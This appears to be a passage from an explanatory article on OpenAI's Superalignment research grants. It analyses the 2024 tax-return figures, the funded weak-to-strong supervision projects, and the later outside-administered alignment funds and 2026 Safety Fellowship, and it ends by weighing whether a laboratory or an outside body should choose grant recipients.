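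Virginia's press release, dated 18 September 2024, describes a project that would start soon. The release came five months after the last date on which OpenAI had hoped to pay. This is weak evidence of a delay, because universities often announce grants long after winning them.

### The grants in the tax return

The fullest record of the awards is OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the Form 990 of its nonprofit. It lists 14 payments for the purpose "Superalignment Research Grant", to 13 institutions:

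| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $170,000 and $102,000 |
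| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

These add up to $4,927,000 of the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away that year. The rest went to other causes, including education and economic opportunity.

Half of the 14 grants were for $200,000 or less, and none came near the $2 million maximum. OpenAI seems to have preferred many modest grants to a few large ones, although the two largest made up nearly 40% of the money in the table. Some of the larger sums may be first instalments. For instance, the $950,000 for Berkeley could be half of a two-year grant. The smaller sums look like full grants, since Virginia and Washington University each announced an award of the same amount as in the return.

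If OpenAI made 50 awards, as many as 36 are missing from the table. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or to foreign organisations in 2024, so it did not pay the student fellowships directly that year. The OpenAI company or one of Schmidt's organisations may have paid for the missing awards, or the nonprofit may have paid some of them in 2025.

Many of them were probably fellowships. Subtracting the 14 grants from the $10 million budget leaves about $5.07 million for the other 36 awards. That is an average of $141,000 each, close to the $150,000 value of a fellowship. This assumes that OpenAI spent the whole budget, that the count of 50 includes students, and that the 14 grants appear in full. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received $150,000, so these could be fellowships paid through the universities, although OpenAI labelled them research grants.

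The $4.9 million is also within $100,000 of the contributions the nonprofit received in 2023, which may have come from Schmidt. These figures would be consistent with a donor's $5 million passing through the nonprofit while OpenAI paid for the other half of the programme outside it. But the nonprofit began 2024 with $22.7 million in assets, so it could have made the grants without that gift.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return on 17 November 2025, 21 months after applications closed. The return lists which institutions received money and how much, but it does not name the researchers or describe their projects.

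### What three of the winners planned to do

Li and Arora are studying the theory of weak-to-strong generalization. They want to explain why a strong model outperforms its weak supervisor and to design training methods that help it improve more.

Chien-Ju Ho, an assistant professor at Washington University, received $133,000 to study when a chess model learns more from the games of weak players than from those of strong ones. In Ballard's *Can weak human supervision train superhuman models?*, Ho described early results suggesting that this happens when data are scarce, probably because weak players reach many positions that experts avoid. Weak players' games are also plentiful online. Chess suits the question because researchers already have chess programs of many strengths, and a program's moves are easier to judge than a language model's advice.

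Yu Meng at the University of Virginia received $200,000 to study training on incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data. Meng's team also planned to compare human-written training data with AI-generated data, and to examine how training should change as human knowledge changes.

All three projects are about learning from imperfect supervision, the subject of the Superalignment team's paper. Three of 50 awards is a small sample, and OpenAI had asked for such work, but the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers favoured proposals close to their own research. The two largest grants could have gone to quite different work.

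OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of the papers its grants paid for. Checking whether recipients made their results public would mean finding the researchers and then searching the acknowledgements in their papers.

### After the team was gone

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. If the grants were on schedule, recipients had been working for only a few weeks. OpenAI does not appear to have announced who took over reading their quarterly emails, holding the office hours and deciding on second instalments, work that would last until 2026 in some cases.

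The nonprofit itself is very unlikely to have run the grants, since it had one employee in 2024. The only officer it paid that year was its treasurer, Chris Clark, who received $12,933, down from $50,000 in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Employees of the company probably ran the grants, but their names are not public.

At least some awards outlasted the team, since Virginia announced Meng's in September. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship after the first year, but it does not appear to have opened a second round or named the first fellows. The loss of the team that created the fellowship is an obvious explanation, though OpenAI has not given one.

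About two thirds of the OpenAI nonprofit's grant money in 2024 went to the Superalignment grants. In its tax return for that year, OpenAI left safety out of the mission statement at the top but described its support for alignment and safety research further down. The omission is therefore poor evidence about what OpenAI was funding, though critics have also pointed to the tax filings as a sign that it lost interest in safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* mentions a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow, which reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the most significant activities on its filings.

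### Letting somebody else choose

While OpenAI was choosing its own grantees, it was also paying into the AI Safety Fund, which an outside organisation managed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had announced the fund in October 2023, two months before the Superalignment call. It had over $10 million from the four companies and philanthropic donors, and the Meridian Institute managed it at first, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded. OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024, about a fifth of what it paid out in Superalignment grants.

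The companies had a particular reason to stay out of the selection, because the AI Safety Fund pays partly for independent tests of what advanced models can do and how safe they are. A company that chose its own testers would have an incentive to choose lenient ones, and its three competitors would have had little reason to trust the results. OpenAI had less at stake in whether Ho's chess experiments succeeded.

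By 2026 OpenAI was using an outside organisation to select alignment research projects too. On 19 February it announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). If Schmidt did pay for half of the 2023 call, OpenAI gave more to the Alignment Project than it had to the call.

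OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation could make AGI safe and that it wanted to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI also said its money would not influence the choice of projects and would only let the fund support more of the teams it had vetted.

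The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's staff judged every application on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The board approved 60, and the institute published the full list.

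About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, four times the rate in OpenAI's call. The two-stage process also spared the roughly 700 applicants rejected at the first stage from writing a full proposal. OpenAI had asked all its applicants for yearly budgets at the start.

This care made the Alignment Project slower. It opened in July 2025 and announced its winners about seven months later, whereas Li and Arora had their award within about four months of the OpenAI call's launch. Winners in the British round may have heard before the public announcement, so the real difference could be smaller.

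### A slower programme at OpenAI

OpenAI still chooses researchers itself. In April 2026 it announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which puts outside researchers, engineers and practitioners in contact with its staff from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, and must produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset. OpenAI (2026) said it would review every application.

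Applications for the fellowship closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. That is 83 days, about three times the 28 it allowed for the Superalignment grants in 2024. The difference was smaller for people who applied early, because the fellowship was open for less than a month. Someone who applied on the first day would wait up to 110 days, compared with 94 for the grants.

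The new fellowship lasts less than five months, compared with a year for the 2023 graduate fellowship. It is open to many more people, including social scientists and security specialists, and it assigns mentors, which the earlier programme lacked. But OpenAI gives fellows API credits rather than access to its internal systems.

### Who should choose?

The main argument for letting a laboratory choose grant recipients is that its staff know things outsiders do not. The Superalignment team had just spent months on weak-to-strong experiments and knew which of its ideas had failed, including some it may never have published. Its members could have recognised a proposal that repeated one of those failures, where an outside panel might have funded it.

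Laboratories can also move faster because they do not need to recruit a panel or negotiate with a manager, though OpenAI's 83-day wait shows that they do not always do so. The 2020 Fast Grants showed that outside reviewers can work quickly too. How long a funder takes seems to depend more on how thoroughly it wants to check the applications.

On the other hand, a laboratory has its own ideas about which research is promising, and it may overlook work that starts from different assumptions. Some researchers who doubt its approach would not apply, and a list of winners would not show this bias. Recipients may also hesitate to criticise a company that will decide on their next instalment or might one day hire them.

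An outside selector reduces these problems but doesn't remove them, because OpenAI can still stop giving to the Alignment Project if it dislikes the results. However, OpenAI's £5.6 million is only about a fifth of the fund's £27 million, so the fund could continue without it, and a recipient who criticised OpenAI would have less to fear. The many other donors, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, matter here as much as the institute's independence.

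Having OpenAI choose the recipients makes most sense for the Safety Fellowship, because its employees have to mentor the people they pick and can judge whom they are able to help. That argument is much weaker for the Superalignment grants, whose recipients worked at their own universities and had to send OpenAI little more than an email every three months. OpenAI could have asked its researchers for technical comments on the best proposals and let people outside the company make the final choice. This would have kept most of the benefit of the researchers' knowledge and given sceptics of OpenAI's approach more reason to apply.
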